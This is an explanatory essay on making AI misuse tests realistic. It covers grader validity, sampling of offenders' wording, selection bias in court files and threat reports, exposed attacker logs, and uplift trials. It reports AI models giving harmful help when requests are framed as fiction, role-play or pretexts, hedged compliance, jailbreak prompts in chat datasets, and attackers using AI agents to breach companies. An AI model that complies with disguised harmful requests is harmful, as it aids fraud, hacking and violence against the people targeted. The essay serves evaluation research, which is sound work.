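# How real offenders phrase requests for information, and what misuse tests of AI should copy

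## What makes a misuse test realistic?

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI model gives help that would serve a harmful act, such as fraud, hacking or violence. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results in technical reports called system cards. Auditors use the scores, and regulators increasingly require the tests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that the European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but that such rules often leave open what makes an evaluation valid.

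*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three testing methods. Automated tests give the model fixed questions or tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model by any means they can think of. In uplift trials, volunteers attempt a task with or without the model. Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover a wide range of cases, but they capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse. Wording also matters most in these tests, because the tester fixes it in advance.

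### How a test runs

The tester starts by writing or collecting a set of harmful requests, usually grouped under headings from a company's usage policy. The tester then gives each request to the model, often as a single-shot prompt, meaning the model answers once and there is no follow-up. A grader reads each reply against a written rubric and decides whether it gave the help asked for. The grader can be a person, but in large tests it is usually another language model. The model's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which it gave that help.

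Anthropic published a typical example in September 2026, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Its testers sent single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the replies that did not further the harm. Through the programming interface, with no added instructions, 94.67% of replies were harmless, so the model gave harmful help to roughly one request in 19. In the claude.ai app, where Anthropic's own instructions precede every conversation, 99.53% were harmless, and the model gave harmful help to roughly one request in 210. These figures leave out the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies to live traffic.

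Some of those failures were a matter of judgement. In one, the model declined to name an injection dose, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. This is close to hedged compliance, where a reply opens with a refusal or warning and then gives the content anyway. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies strictly, and laxer grading would have made the model look safer.

Making requests more realistic won't fix a test whose grader counts the wrong thing. Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much scores depend on the grader. They took five public benchmarks, each a standard set of requests with its own grader, ran all the requests through 13 open models, and had every grader score every reply. On the requests from a benchmark named ForbiddenQuestions, its own grader rated 97% of replies unsafe, while the grader from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, rated about 12% of the same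 replies unsafe. Across the whole study, changing the grader moved scores more than changing the requests (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat it as suggestive.

### One request in three wordings

Suppose a man wants his employer to reimburse him for a plumbing repair that never happened. He could ask for the same invoice in three ways. In an open request, he would say he wants a fake invoice to put through his expenses. In a bare request, he would ask for a plumber's invoice with a certain date and amount, without saying why. With a pretext, a false innocent purpose or identity, he would say he is the plumber and has lost his copy of the bill.

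Suppose the model refuses the open request, which contains a triggering cue (a word or phrase that openly signals harm), and answers the other two. Its compliance rate would be 0% on a benchmark of open requests and 100% on a benchmark of bare requests. If one fraudster in ten is open about the purpose, six leave it out and three use a pretext, the same model's compliance rate for actual fraudsters is 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1, or 90%. These shares are made up, and a tester would have to find the real ones to calculate the rate for actual fraudsters.

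Models respond differently depending on the purpose a user gives. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that failures in several areas clustered in requests that users presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. The model was more willing to produce content in these cases than when the harmful intent was clear.

Leaving out the purpose can make a request look innocent, though. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) has one set of requests that avoids stated intent and another that states it. Experts who reviewed the first set found most of it clearly aimed at misuse, but noted that requests without a stated intent more easily allow an innocent reading. Some benchmarks include requests so open to an innocent reading that answering them does not show a model is dangerous. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed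 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under political activities, it judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine.

The bare invoice request is the extreme case, because an innocent request for the same information can match it word for word, and no grader can tell the two apart from the text. The best response then depends on the base rate, the share of all people asking the question who mean harm. A model that refuses everyone to stop a few fraudsters will also refuse many honest users, such as plumbers. Anthropic keeps a separate set of sensitive but acceptable requests to watch for this. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them through the programming interface.

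### Ecological and construct validity

Psychologists were arguing about realistic tests long before chatbots existed. In 1899 Wesley Mills complained that Edward Thorndike's experiments, which shut cats in small boxes to see how they learned to get out, could reveal nothing about normal cat behaviour. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without naming anything concrete that was wrong with them. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) recount this dispute in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* because they think psychologists are still having it, now under the name of ecological validity.

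Ecological validity usually means the degree to which a test's conditions resemble those to which its result is applied. Egon Brunswik, who coined the term in the 1940s, meant something narrower, the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the environment that it indicates. The modern sense is closer to another of his ideas, representative design. Experimenters already carefully sampled people from the population they wanted to learn about, and Brunswik wanted them to sample situations too, from a "target ecology" that they had to specify beforehand. Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity differently in 1977, as the extent to which the setting a study's subjects experience has the properties the investigator assumes it has. A laboratory can meet this definition in a study of how children react to a strange room, but it is a poor place to study how they behave at home.

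Holleman and colleagues object that researchers now apply the term "ecological validity" to stimuli, tasks, settings, results and even theories, seldom say which definition they mean, and use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. They advise researchers to stop appealing to the "real world" and name the specific context they are interested in. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a 2026 review, found ten studies that still used "ecological" mainly to mean relevant to real life.

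Calling a misuse test "realistic" means nothing until the tester says which users it is meant to represent, such as people who forge invoices and write in English to a free chatbot. Requests that are realistic for those users may be unrealistic for a ransomware gang. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, a clinical psychology review of tests for people with schizophrenia, defines ecological validity as how well test performance predicts behaviour outside the clinic. It treats resemblance to everyday demands ("verisimilitude"), which assessors judge by eye, as one dimension of that validity. A set of requests could likewise look just like fraudsters' messages and still be a poor predictor of how often fraudsters get help.

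Brunswik's original meaning is also useful. A word like "fake" is a cue to the asker's intent. If every harmful request in a benchmark contains such a word and no innocent one does, the cue predicts intent perfectly, and a model can score well by reacting to the word alone. How well the cue predicts intent among real users is a separate empirical question.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits the original formulation to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. In that formulation, different tests of the same thing should agree with each other, and tests of different things should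 agree less.

In an analysis they call exploratory, Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how their five benchmarks ranked models on different harms. The benchmarks' fraud rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with each other, slightly higher than the 0.81 between a benchmark's fraud ranking and its own rankings on other harms. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's privacy ranking depended more on which benchmark the tester picked than on anything the benchmarks had in common under that heading.

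A test can have one kind of validity and lack the other. If a tester copied fraudsters' messages exactly but used a grader that counts any friendly answer as harm, the test would measure friendliness. A set of invoice requests in which users admit they are planning fraud, scored by a careful grader, may measure very well whether a model refuses such users. Its ecological validity would still be low for fraudsters who don't mention their plans.

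### The offenders who exist and the determined expert

Developers want to learn two things from these tests, often from a single percentage. The first is how often a model helps real offenders, which is an average over people with their actual wording, skill and patience. The second is whether a determined expert could get the help at all, which is a worst case. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers have and how often, and under what conditions they work.

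Counting a request as a success if any try works can, by itself, shift a test from the average towards the worst case. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 3% with three tries and 98% with 392, the number used in one study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. They also sent each of the 160 requests mentioned above, without rewording, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, with its randomness set high. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The earlier study, with one try per request and a different grader, had reported 31%.

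Realistic phrasing matters mainly when a tester is estimating the average, because the mix of wordings is then part of what the tester is measuring, as the invoice arithmetic shows. An expert attacker will try many wordings and keep whichever works, however odd it looks, so a worst-case tester should do the same, even if no offender has ever written that way. The time, money and access that the tester allows the expert should still be plausible.

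*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a test shows when the model gives no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 520 requests, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, a model that fails one time in 100 has a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers. A model that fails one time in 1,000 has a 59% chance, and the tester would need about 3,000 requests to push that below 5%. Rewording one invoice request ten times does not produce ten independent requests. By Kaur's correction, even a mild correlation of 0.1 within groups of ten related requests cuts 520 requests to the equivalent of about 270. A test with no harmful answers is almost no evidence on whether an expert could obtain the help by any method, while a single harmful answer that others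 can reproduce comes close to settling it.

Neither the average nor the worst case measures uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the person could have found or done without it. A model that fills in the fake invoice has complied fully, but it has saved the person perhaps ten minutes of work with a word processor template. A partial hint on a hard technical problem might matter far more. A compliance rate weights both replies according to the grader's rubric, and most rubrics cover only the reply, not what the person could have done without it.

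### The features to compare

Five features of a request can differ between a benchmark and an offender, and they affect different parts of a test.

| Feature | In the invoice case | What it changes in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | He writes "fake", or just "invoice" | Whether the model meets a triggering cue |
| Stated purpose | True, missing or a pretext | How far the request differs from its benign twin |
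| Size of the task | One invoice, or a whole expenses fraud with a made-up supplier and letters | What the grader must look for, since one piece may be harmless alone |
| Persistence | After a refusal he gives up, rewords or opens a new account | Whether to count single prompts or sessions |
| Use of other sources | A template, a search engine, a friend in accounts, another chatbot | How much uplift the model can give |

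A session is all the requests one person makes in pursuit of one aim, across turns, days or accounts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on isolated single exchanges, so most cannot capture a session. Anthropic adds longer conversations in which a simulated user plays the offender. Its policy experts write the user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model writes the messages. The simulated user persists, but only in ways the experts thought of.

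Such guesses are hard to check against real offenders. Kaur compared requests from AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 ordinary chatbot queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the ordinary queries. The benchmark requests could still be realistic, because real attackers may not write like ordinary users either. Settling the question would take a large collection of real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no public one.

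## How can anyone know what offenders ask?

No public collection of real attackers' requests exists, so testers have to work from records made for other purposes. Police compile them to get convictions, and security companies to protect their customers. Each kind of record includes only parts of a request and omits some attackers entirely.

| Evidence | Kept word for word | Summarised or lost | Who is missing |
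|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Every query, with its time | Nearly everything, for outsiders, who mostly see totals | People who ask elsewhere |
| Forum archives | Public posts and replies | Private messages, unless someone leaks them | People who read without posting |
| Seized devices and court files | Searches and chats still on the device | Whatever the lawyers don't quote | Offenders nobody caught |
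| Interviews with former offenders | Answers to the interviewer | The original requests | Active offenders, and anyone who declines |
| Threat reports (companies' published accounts of misuse they have detected) | A few quoted requests | Most of each conversation | Misuse the company missed |
| Exposed attacker records | Often whole sessions | Whatever the finder doesn't publish | Attackers who secure their servers |
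| Public chat logs | Whole conversations, minus personal details | What the user did next | People who won't have their chats published |
| Stand-ins (researchers, volunteers or simulated users who play the offender) | Everything, if the study logs it | Often the prompts, which appear as counts | Actual offenders |

### Searches, posts and court files

People rarely tell a search engine why they want something, because they gain nothing by it. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a log of bare queries that the same people would leave out their purpose with a chatbot, which might refuse them or ask what the information is for. Forum posts mislead in the opposite direction, because someone new to a fraud forum is writing to people who may share his aim. He can be open about it there, and may exaggerate his experience to get a reply, but he could still be guarded with a company's chatbot.

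A seized phone can hold a complete history of searches and chats, but the public usually sees only the messages that lawyers quote. A prosecutor who has to prove intent will quote the request that shows it most plainly. The requests left out look more ordinary, and a model would have had the most trouble recognising those as harmful.

Former offenders can tell interviewers why they chose a wording, what they didn't dare to ask and whom they asked instead, none of which appears in a log. But they are unlikely to remember the exact words of a message from two years ago. For organised groups such as Boko Haram, whose members' chat histories seldom reach a court, interviews may still be the best evidence.

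Some organisations collect public cases. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports that the group's incident tracker holds more than 30 cases in which an AI tool gave someone practical help with terrorism, mass violence or violent extremism. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily make those deaths possible. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, found no public case in which generative AI clearly provided a capability that would have been hard to get by other means. It also doubted whether at least two of the three attack cases it discussed were terrorism, so any count depends on how the collector defines terrorism.

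Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation behind the tracker, describes arrests and prosecutions that cite an AI model as a "lagging indicator". They reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and only the conduct that led to a charge. A trial in late 2026 may concern a 2024 chatbot that refused different requests and had users with different habits.

### What selection does to a percentage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher collects 100 court cases in which someone asked a chatbot for help with fraud, and in 80 of them the person stated the purpose openly. Suppose also that people who state their purpose openly have a 5% chance of being caught, and everyone else has a 1% chance. The 80 open cases then represent 80 ÷ 0.05 = 1,600 people, and the other 20 represent 20 ÷ 0.01 = 2,000. The true share of people who asked openly is 1,600 out of 3,600, or about 44%.

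Only the ratio between the two chances matters. If r is the open share among recorded cases and open askers are k times as likely to end up in the record, then

true share = (r/k) ÷ (r/k + 1 − r) = 0.16 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.44.

A model that refuses every open request and answers all the others would comply with 20% of requests on a benchmark that copied the court cases, but with 56% of requests from the whole group of fraudsters.

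Nobody knows the value of k. The true share would be 67% if k were 2, and 29% if k were 10. The effects of several filters can also multiply. If open askers are five times as likely to be caught, and prosecutors are twice as likely to publish a request that states its purpose, those two filters alone make k 10. Gathering 1,000 court cases instead of 100 would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

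The bias could also run the other way. If chatbots refuse most open requests and some of those people then give up, they never commit the fraud or reach a court. People who ask openly would then be rarer in court files than among everyone who asked. A tester can get some idea of which way the bias runs by comparing court files with a source that people end up in by a different route.

### Threat reports and attackers' own logs

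A company that runs a chatbot can see far more than a court, including the conversations of people who never committed a crime. Its investigators can't read every conversation, so they look mainly at those flagged by an automatic detector or a tip. If the detector reacts to triggering cues, threat reports will contain too many people who ask openly, for the same reason that court files might.

Published accounts also tend to describe requests instead of reproducing them. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) relays research by the security company Gambit Security on a hacker who wrote to Claude in Spanish. The article describes in English the role and tasks the hacker gave the chatbot. A tester could learn the hacker's aims from this description but couldn't reconstruct the phrasing.

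Attackers' own records are better evidence of how they phrase requests. Coding agents, AI tools that write and run software, often leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected many of these logs and published extracts, including one attacker's colloquial Turkish next to a translation. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos found the logs because attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

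When an attacker leaves a server open, it exposes blunt and guarded prompts alike, so k should be closer to 1 than in court files. It may not be exactly 1, since people who are careless with servers could be careless with words too.

Even these logs have gaps. Cisco Talos recovered instruction files, tools and stolen data from one French-speaking attacker, but no conversation. In a case involving a group of hijacked computers that mined cryptocurrency, it had conversations with an AI model, but none directly tied the model to the mining software.

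A full transcript may also not show whether a stated purpose is true. Many users in the logs described their work as authorised security testing, and Cisco Talos found it hard to tell who had a client and who had made up the story. One workspace listed the permitted targets and rewards of a real programme that pays people to report flaws, and its owner appeared to be a legitimate researcher. In another set of 64 sessions, the evidence for genuine consultancy was mixed. A tester who counted every such claim as a pretext would overstate how often offenders lie.

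Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes what is probably the most detailed record of a single attacker. He copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded his whole working directory and passed it to researchers at OALABS. They recovered over 1,000 sessions containing his prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' internal reasoning.

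These sessions are still a sample of one for a tester who wants to know how attackers in general write. If the tester pooled them with the logs of 20 other attackers and counted prompts, the result would mostly reflect this man's habits. Help Net Security also notes that the copied Claude agent had previously belonged to a software developer, so anyone who uses such logs has to check who typed what.

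Exposed logs also come mainly from people who run coding agents on servers, so they don't include someone who forges invoices with a free chatbot on his phone.

### Public chat logs

Public chat logs show what people type when nobody has accused them of anything. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered two free chatbots, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to anyone who agreed twice that the conversations could be published, with no account needed. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected over a million conversations in 68 languages from 204,736 IP addresses, and they removed names, phone numbers and other personal details before release.

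Finding the offenders among them is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic toxicity detectors, Detoxify and one from OpenAI, and 10.46% of user messages were flagged by at least one of them. OpenAI's detector flagged fewer than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged, and 88.5% of the user messages it flagged were sexual. The detectors have categories for insults, threats, hate, self-harm and violence, among others, but not for fraud or hacking. Neither detector would flag a polite request for a plumber's invoice, so the 10.46% is not an estimate of how many users wanted help with a crime.

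The users are also unusual. Zhao and colleagues note that their chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site popular with programmers, and that links to them spread on Reddit. They add that anonymity may have attracted people with more toxic requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free use without a login could also have drawn people on lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model's limits. But a cautious offender has good reason to avoid a service that tells users twice that it may publish their messages. WildChat could therefore contain too much shocking material and too little criminal planning.

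Many users in another large collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, were trying out the models. The collection holds a million conversations from 2023, taken from a demonstration chatbot and a site for comparing models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions in which users probe the models, often starting with adversarial prompts. A request for a bomb recipe may come from someone checking whether the model refuses, so a benchmark that copies it may reproduce a tester's wording rather than an offender's.

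Sessions are also hard to reconstruct from these logs. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address. An address can change when someone moves or reconnects, and several people can share one. For this reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) treats WildChat results about individual users with caution. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked chats where one person seemed to be using several addresses, and notes that the latest release leaves out some users who asked to be removed.

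Counting messages can greatly overstate how many people make a request. One ready-made prompt for getting around the chatbot's restrictions appeared 3,903 times in WildChat, but Zhao and colleagues traced it to only 211 users, who sent it about 18 times each on average.

Chats can also become public by accident. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google search results included Claude conversations that users had shared by link, among them programming chats, erotica and fake book reviews. People mostly make such links to show someone else a conversation, so the shared chats are unlikely to include plans that users wanted to hide.

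### Stand-ins

Researchers can avoid having to find offenders by recruiting people to do what an offender might do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials.

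Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis added afterwards estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

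The size of the uplift depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems done entirely at a computer from about 5% to over 17%.

Hong and colleagues describe participants' questions to the models mainly in numbers. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the 37 days that a typical participant attended. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

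In the transcripts, participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices often can't spot a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in many biology benchmarks and use technical terms. If they are right, the questions in such benchmarks don't use the words a novice would, whatever the novice intends.

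An offender's situation differs from a participant's in ways that probably affect how they word requests. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, and they had no reason to fear the researchers who logged their chats. They had four hours a day in an equipped laboratory and four hours of training in using AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous topics. The rules also barred participants from posting on forums or messaging anyone for advice, which an offender might try first.

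The participants were in effect writing benign twins, which are innocent requests for much the same information an offender would want. A participant who told the model he was growing cells for a study was telling the truth. The transcripts are good evidence of how novices break up a long task and which other sources they use. They can't show how often an offender would lie about his purpose, and they are weak evidence of what he would do when a model refused.

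## What did offenders search for and ask other people before chatbots?

Before chatbots, people who wanted to learn how to commit a crime could use a search engine, read what others had posted, or ask someone. Search engines matched words, so users had to guess which words would be on the page they wanted. Someone they asked could misunderstand them, ask why they wanted to know, or report them to the police. Researchers have collected large numbers of both searches and questions to other people, but only for a few crimes, mainly child sexual abuse material, spying on partners, hacking and drug dealing. For terrorism, they know much more about where offenders looked than about the words they used.

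### Blunt searches

Tor is a network that hides where its users are and hosts websites that ordinary browsers can't open. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024) analysed 110 million sessions, each a run of consecutive queries by one user, from a search engine for Tor sites. In 11.1% of the sessions, or about 12.3 million, the user was explicitly looking for child sexual abuse material. A blunt two-word name for it was one of the search engine's most common queries. Most of these users added little detail, and only about 4% of the sessions gave a child's exact age.

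The searchers probably felt safe because Tor hid their identities. They also needed to use words that appeared on the sites, most of which were open about what they offered. Nurmi and colleagues recognised 85.4% of the abuse sites from their text using a list of explicit phrases, while the rest avoided the obvious words. If searchers avoided those words equally often, the true share of sessions would be about 13%. But searchers may be more or less careful than site owners, and the session count can't show what proportion of searchers were blunt, because the researchers identified them by their blunt wording.

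A few hundred queries came from people who wanted to stop viewing the material. Some of them used the same blunt name for it, so a filter that reacted only to the name would treat them like everyone else who used it. Many more people want to stop than say so in their queries. Three Tor search engines showed a questionnaire to people whose searches matched any of 179 phrases, and 48.1% of those who answered the relevant question said they wanted to stop.

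Searchers on file-sharing networks could be just as direct. Steel (2009), in *Child Pornography in Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found that the most common query on the largest such network was for child abuse material. Latapy, Magnien and Fournier estimated that only about 0.25% of queries in a large file-sharing system were of this kind, and that a little over 0.2% of users entered one. Both findings can be true because people search these networks for so many different songs and films that even the most common query can be a tiny share of the total.

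The gap between 0.25% on a file-sharing system and 11.1% on Tor is partly due to different units, since a session with several queries has several chances to count. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in who uses each service, so testers can't use the Tor figure as a base rate for a chatbot used by the general public.

### Spying on a partner in ordinary words

People who want to spy on a partner can often use the same search terms as worried parents. For a 2018 study, Chatterjee and colleagues gathered queries that such a person might type, starting with a few phrases and following the search engines' suggestions. According to SC Media's *Researchers find abundance of legitimate apps used to stalk intimate partners*, 65% of the results they examined led to blogs, videos or forums about monitoring a partner. The researchers also found many apps with a legitimate purpose, such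 as child safety or recovering a stolen phone, that worked just as well for spying.

Other queries do mention the partner, and Google's app store blocks some of them. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022) found that this blocking worked much better in some languages than in others. A word that triggers a safeguard in English may not trigger it in translation, so testing only in English could make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

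In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2020), Tseng, Bellini and colleagues studied people who asked other people questions. They downloaded nearly 19,000 threads from five public forums. Two of the forums were almost entirely advertising for spyware, so the researchers read 250 randomly chosen threads from each of the other three. In 370 of the 750, someone discussed using technology to monitor a partner or otherwise invade the partner's privacy.

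These posters wrote far more than a searcher would. Most began with a long account of the relationship, usually involving a suspected affair, and asked what to do next. Others wanted technical help, such as a way to read a wife's messages, and many admitted in the same post that they had already gone through a partner's texts or emails. They were open about what they wanted to do, and many seem to have thought it justified. Tseng and colleagues counted a thread only if someone in it discussed an intention to monitor a partner, so the 370 threads exclude purely technical questions that drew purely technical answers.

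People could be open about their aim without using suspicious words. Tseng and colleagues tested whether five plain words, including "spy" and "track", could pick out the relevant threads. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1, the word search scored 0.62. On one forum, readers judged 51% of the sampled threads relevant, but only about 17% of all its threads contained any of the five words. Even if all of those were relevant, roughly two thirds of the forum's relevant threads would still contain none of the words.

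In about a third of the relevant threads, someone made a fairly harmless request and the replies suggested spying on their partner, or spying more intrusively. One poster asked for advice on a painful situation, and an hour later a stranger recommended recording equipment and spyware. In a handful of threads, replies instead told the poster that the snooping was unhealthy, or warned that it could lead to a criminal record or ruin a divorce case.

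Far more people read these threads than wrote in them. On a forum about investigative equipment, only 462 people had ever posted, but the average thread had over 3,400 views. A moderator there told one newcomer to browse the archive because there was no need to wait for an answer. Some views were repeat visits, but many readers must have found what they wanted without writing a question.

### Slang and code

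Hackers ask each other a lot of questions too. In *Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums* (2018), Caines, Pastrana and colleagues had three people label 2,200 posts from HackForums, a large hacking forum. Nearly half of the posts came from a board for beginners. Requests for information made up 19.5% of the labels, requests for a product or service 2%, and tutorials only 0.7%. Slang, misspellings and bad grammar were so common that standard language-processing software couldn't handle the posts.

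Many of these questions had nothing to do with crime. The sample included boards about Windows 10 and the game World of Warcraft, and Caines and colleagues' example of a request for information is a question about when a piece of software will come out. They labelled each post for "author intent", but by this they meant its tone, such as gratitude or aggression, so the labels can't be used to work out which askers meant harm. The three labellers also agreed on tone much less often than on whether a post was a question, and Caines and colleagues admit that some of the labels were guesswork.

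Some offenders use code words. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, built a program that finds words that appear alongside different words on criminal forums than on Reddit. If an ordinary word keeps appearing beside drug terms, it may well stand for a drug. They ran the program on about 376,000 threads from four forums, written between 2008 and 2016, and it reported 3,462 terms. They checked by hand 200 that weren't on their list of known jargon and confirmed 91%.

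Much of this vocabulary doesn't hide what the writer means. The largest group, 910 terms, consists of abbreviations and deliberate misspellings, and many of the hacking terms are just the names of malware programs. The drug terms are closer to a code, since many are everyday words that mean something else to outsiders. The program found 736 drug terms, and 692 of them were missing from the lists of drug slang that the US Drug Enforcement Administration publishes.

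It is hard to say how common coded language was. Yuan and colleagues report that 376,989 of the threads they analysed, or 25%, contained at least one of the terms. But Seyler (2020), who reused their data, gives 376,989 as the size of the whole collection from the four criminal forums. The 25% therefore appears to be the criminal forums' share of all the threads, including Reddit's, and testers shouldn't use it as the proportion of offenders who write in code.

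Yuan and colleagues also used the coded terms to find 675 Reddit threads about criminal activity, most of them about buying drugs or reviewing dealers. In 48.3% of these threads, nobody used the plain name for the type of thing they were discussing. The rest contained both coded and plain words, so the coded words there probably weren't meant to keep the topic secret. Because the researchers found the threads by searching for coded terms, they couldn't count criminal threads that used only plain language.

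A code like this is of little use in an ordinary search engine. For almost every term, the top ten Google results were reputable websites, presumably about the word's everyday meaning. Coded words work when the buyer and seller both know them. They can also work on Tor, where some people in Nurmi and colleagues' data searched with an abbreviation that abuse sites use as a label. Someone who wants general instructions from a stranger or a machine has less reason to use them.

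### Where terrorists learned

Researchers have no comparable collection of terrorists' searches, so they have relied mostly on court records and news reports. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2017) used these to build a database of 223 jihadist and far-right offenders who were convicted in British courts or died carrying out an attack in the United Kingdom. The cases run from 1990 to 2014.

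| What the offender did online | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|
| Learned about some part of the intended activity | 54% |
| Prepared an attack with online resources | 32% |
| Communicated with other radicals | 29% |
| Got past an obstacle in planning an attack | 10% |
| Chose a target after online research | 9% |
| Looked for a religious, social or political authority's approval | 5% |

These percentages are probably too low. Gill and colleagues counted a behaviour as absent whenever no source mentioned it, but sources ruled a behaviour out less than 5% of the time. Also, half of the convictions were for offences like fundraising or spreading propaganda, which don't require preparing an attack. If everyone who prepared an attack online belonged to the other half, the figure for that half would be 64%. The share who learned online rose to 76% from 2012 onward, though journalists may also have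 become more likely to report it.

Offenders with harder tasks learned online more often. Among people who plotted an attack, those who used or planned to use a homemade bomb had 3.3 times the odds of having learned online compared with the rest. Those who plotted against government targets had 4.5 times the odds of those who plotted against civilians. People who attempted simpler attacks, such as arson or unarmed assault, were less likely to have gone online to learn.

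Some of the other comparisons are less reliable. In the article's results section, lone attackers had higher odds of learning online than group members, but its summary lists group membership among the factors associated with online learning. In the British data, far-right offenders had over three times the jihadists' odds of learning online, but Gill and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 119 lone attackers in which jihadists were more likely to have done so (65% against 37%). A tester shouldn't assume that one ideology produces more questions than another.

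Offenders who learned online usually met people too. Their odds of having dealt with a wider network face to face were 4.4 times those of offenders who didn't learn online. Gill and colleagues suggest that plotters divided their questions between the two, perhaps looking up a technical matter online and discussing in person whether a target was legitimate. If so, their search logs would contain mostly technical questions even if they also had moral or tactical ones.

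Some offenders kept moral questions offline, but one man asked Google, with spelling mistakes, when Islam allows killing. Although his question contains an obvious triggering cue, he didn't ask for technical help, and a student of religion could have asked nearly the same thing.

### Why instructions weren't enough

People who found instructions could not always carry them out. In *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) distinguishes *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that can be written in a manual, from *mētis*, practical know-how that people get from experience. A bread recipe can give the oven temperature and baking time, but a baker learns to tell when dough is ready by handling it. Kenney argues that terrorists need both kinds of knowledge, and he disputes the common view that the internet can replace training camps and practice.

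Researchers disagree about how much online manuals matter. Conway, Parker and Looney note that many academics think the instructions in jihadist online magazines play a role. Sceptics reply that many bomb recipes contain errors and that only hands-on training is reliable, at least for making bombs. Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet A Virtual Training Camp*, asked whether militant groups were making an organised effort to train followers online, and concluded that the internet was more like a "pre-school of jihad" than a university.

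Some attackers taught themselves to make bombs, getting their practical experience by trial and error. Anders Breivik, who attacked Oslo and a youth camp in 2011, said he spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions online, then two months making the explosives (Stenersen, 2013, *‘Bomb-Making for Beginners’*). Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, reportedly took ideas from far-right literature and experimented on an abandoned farm.

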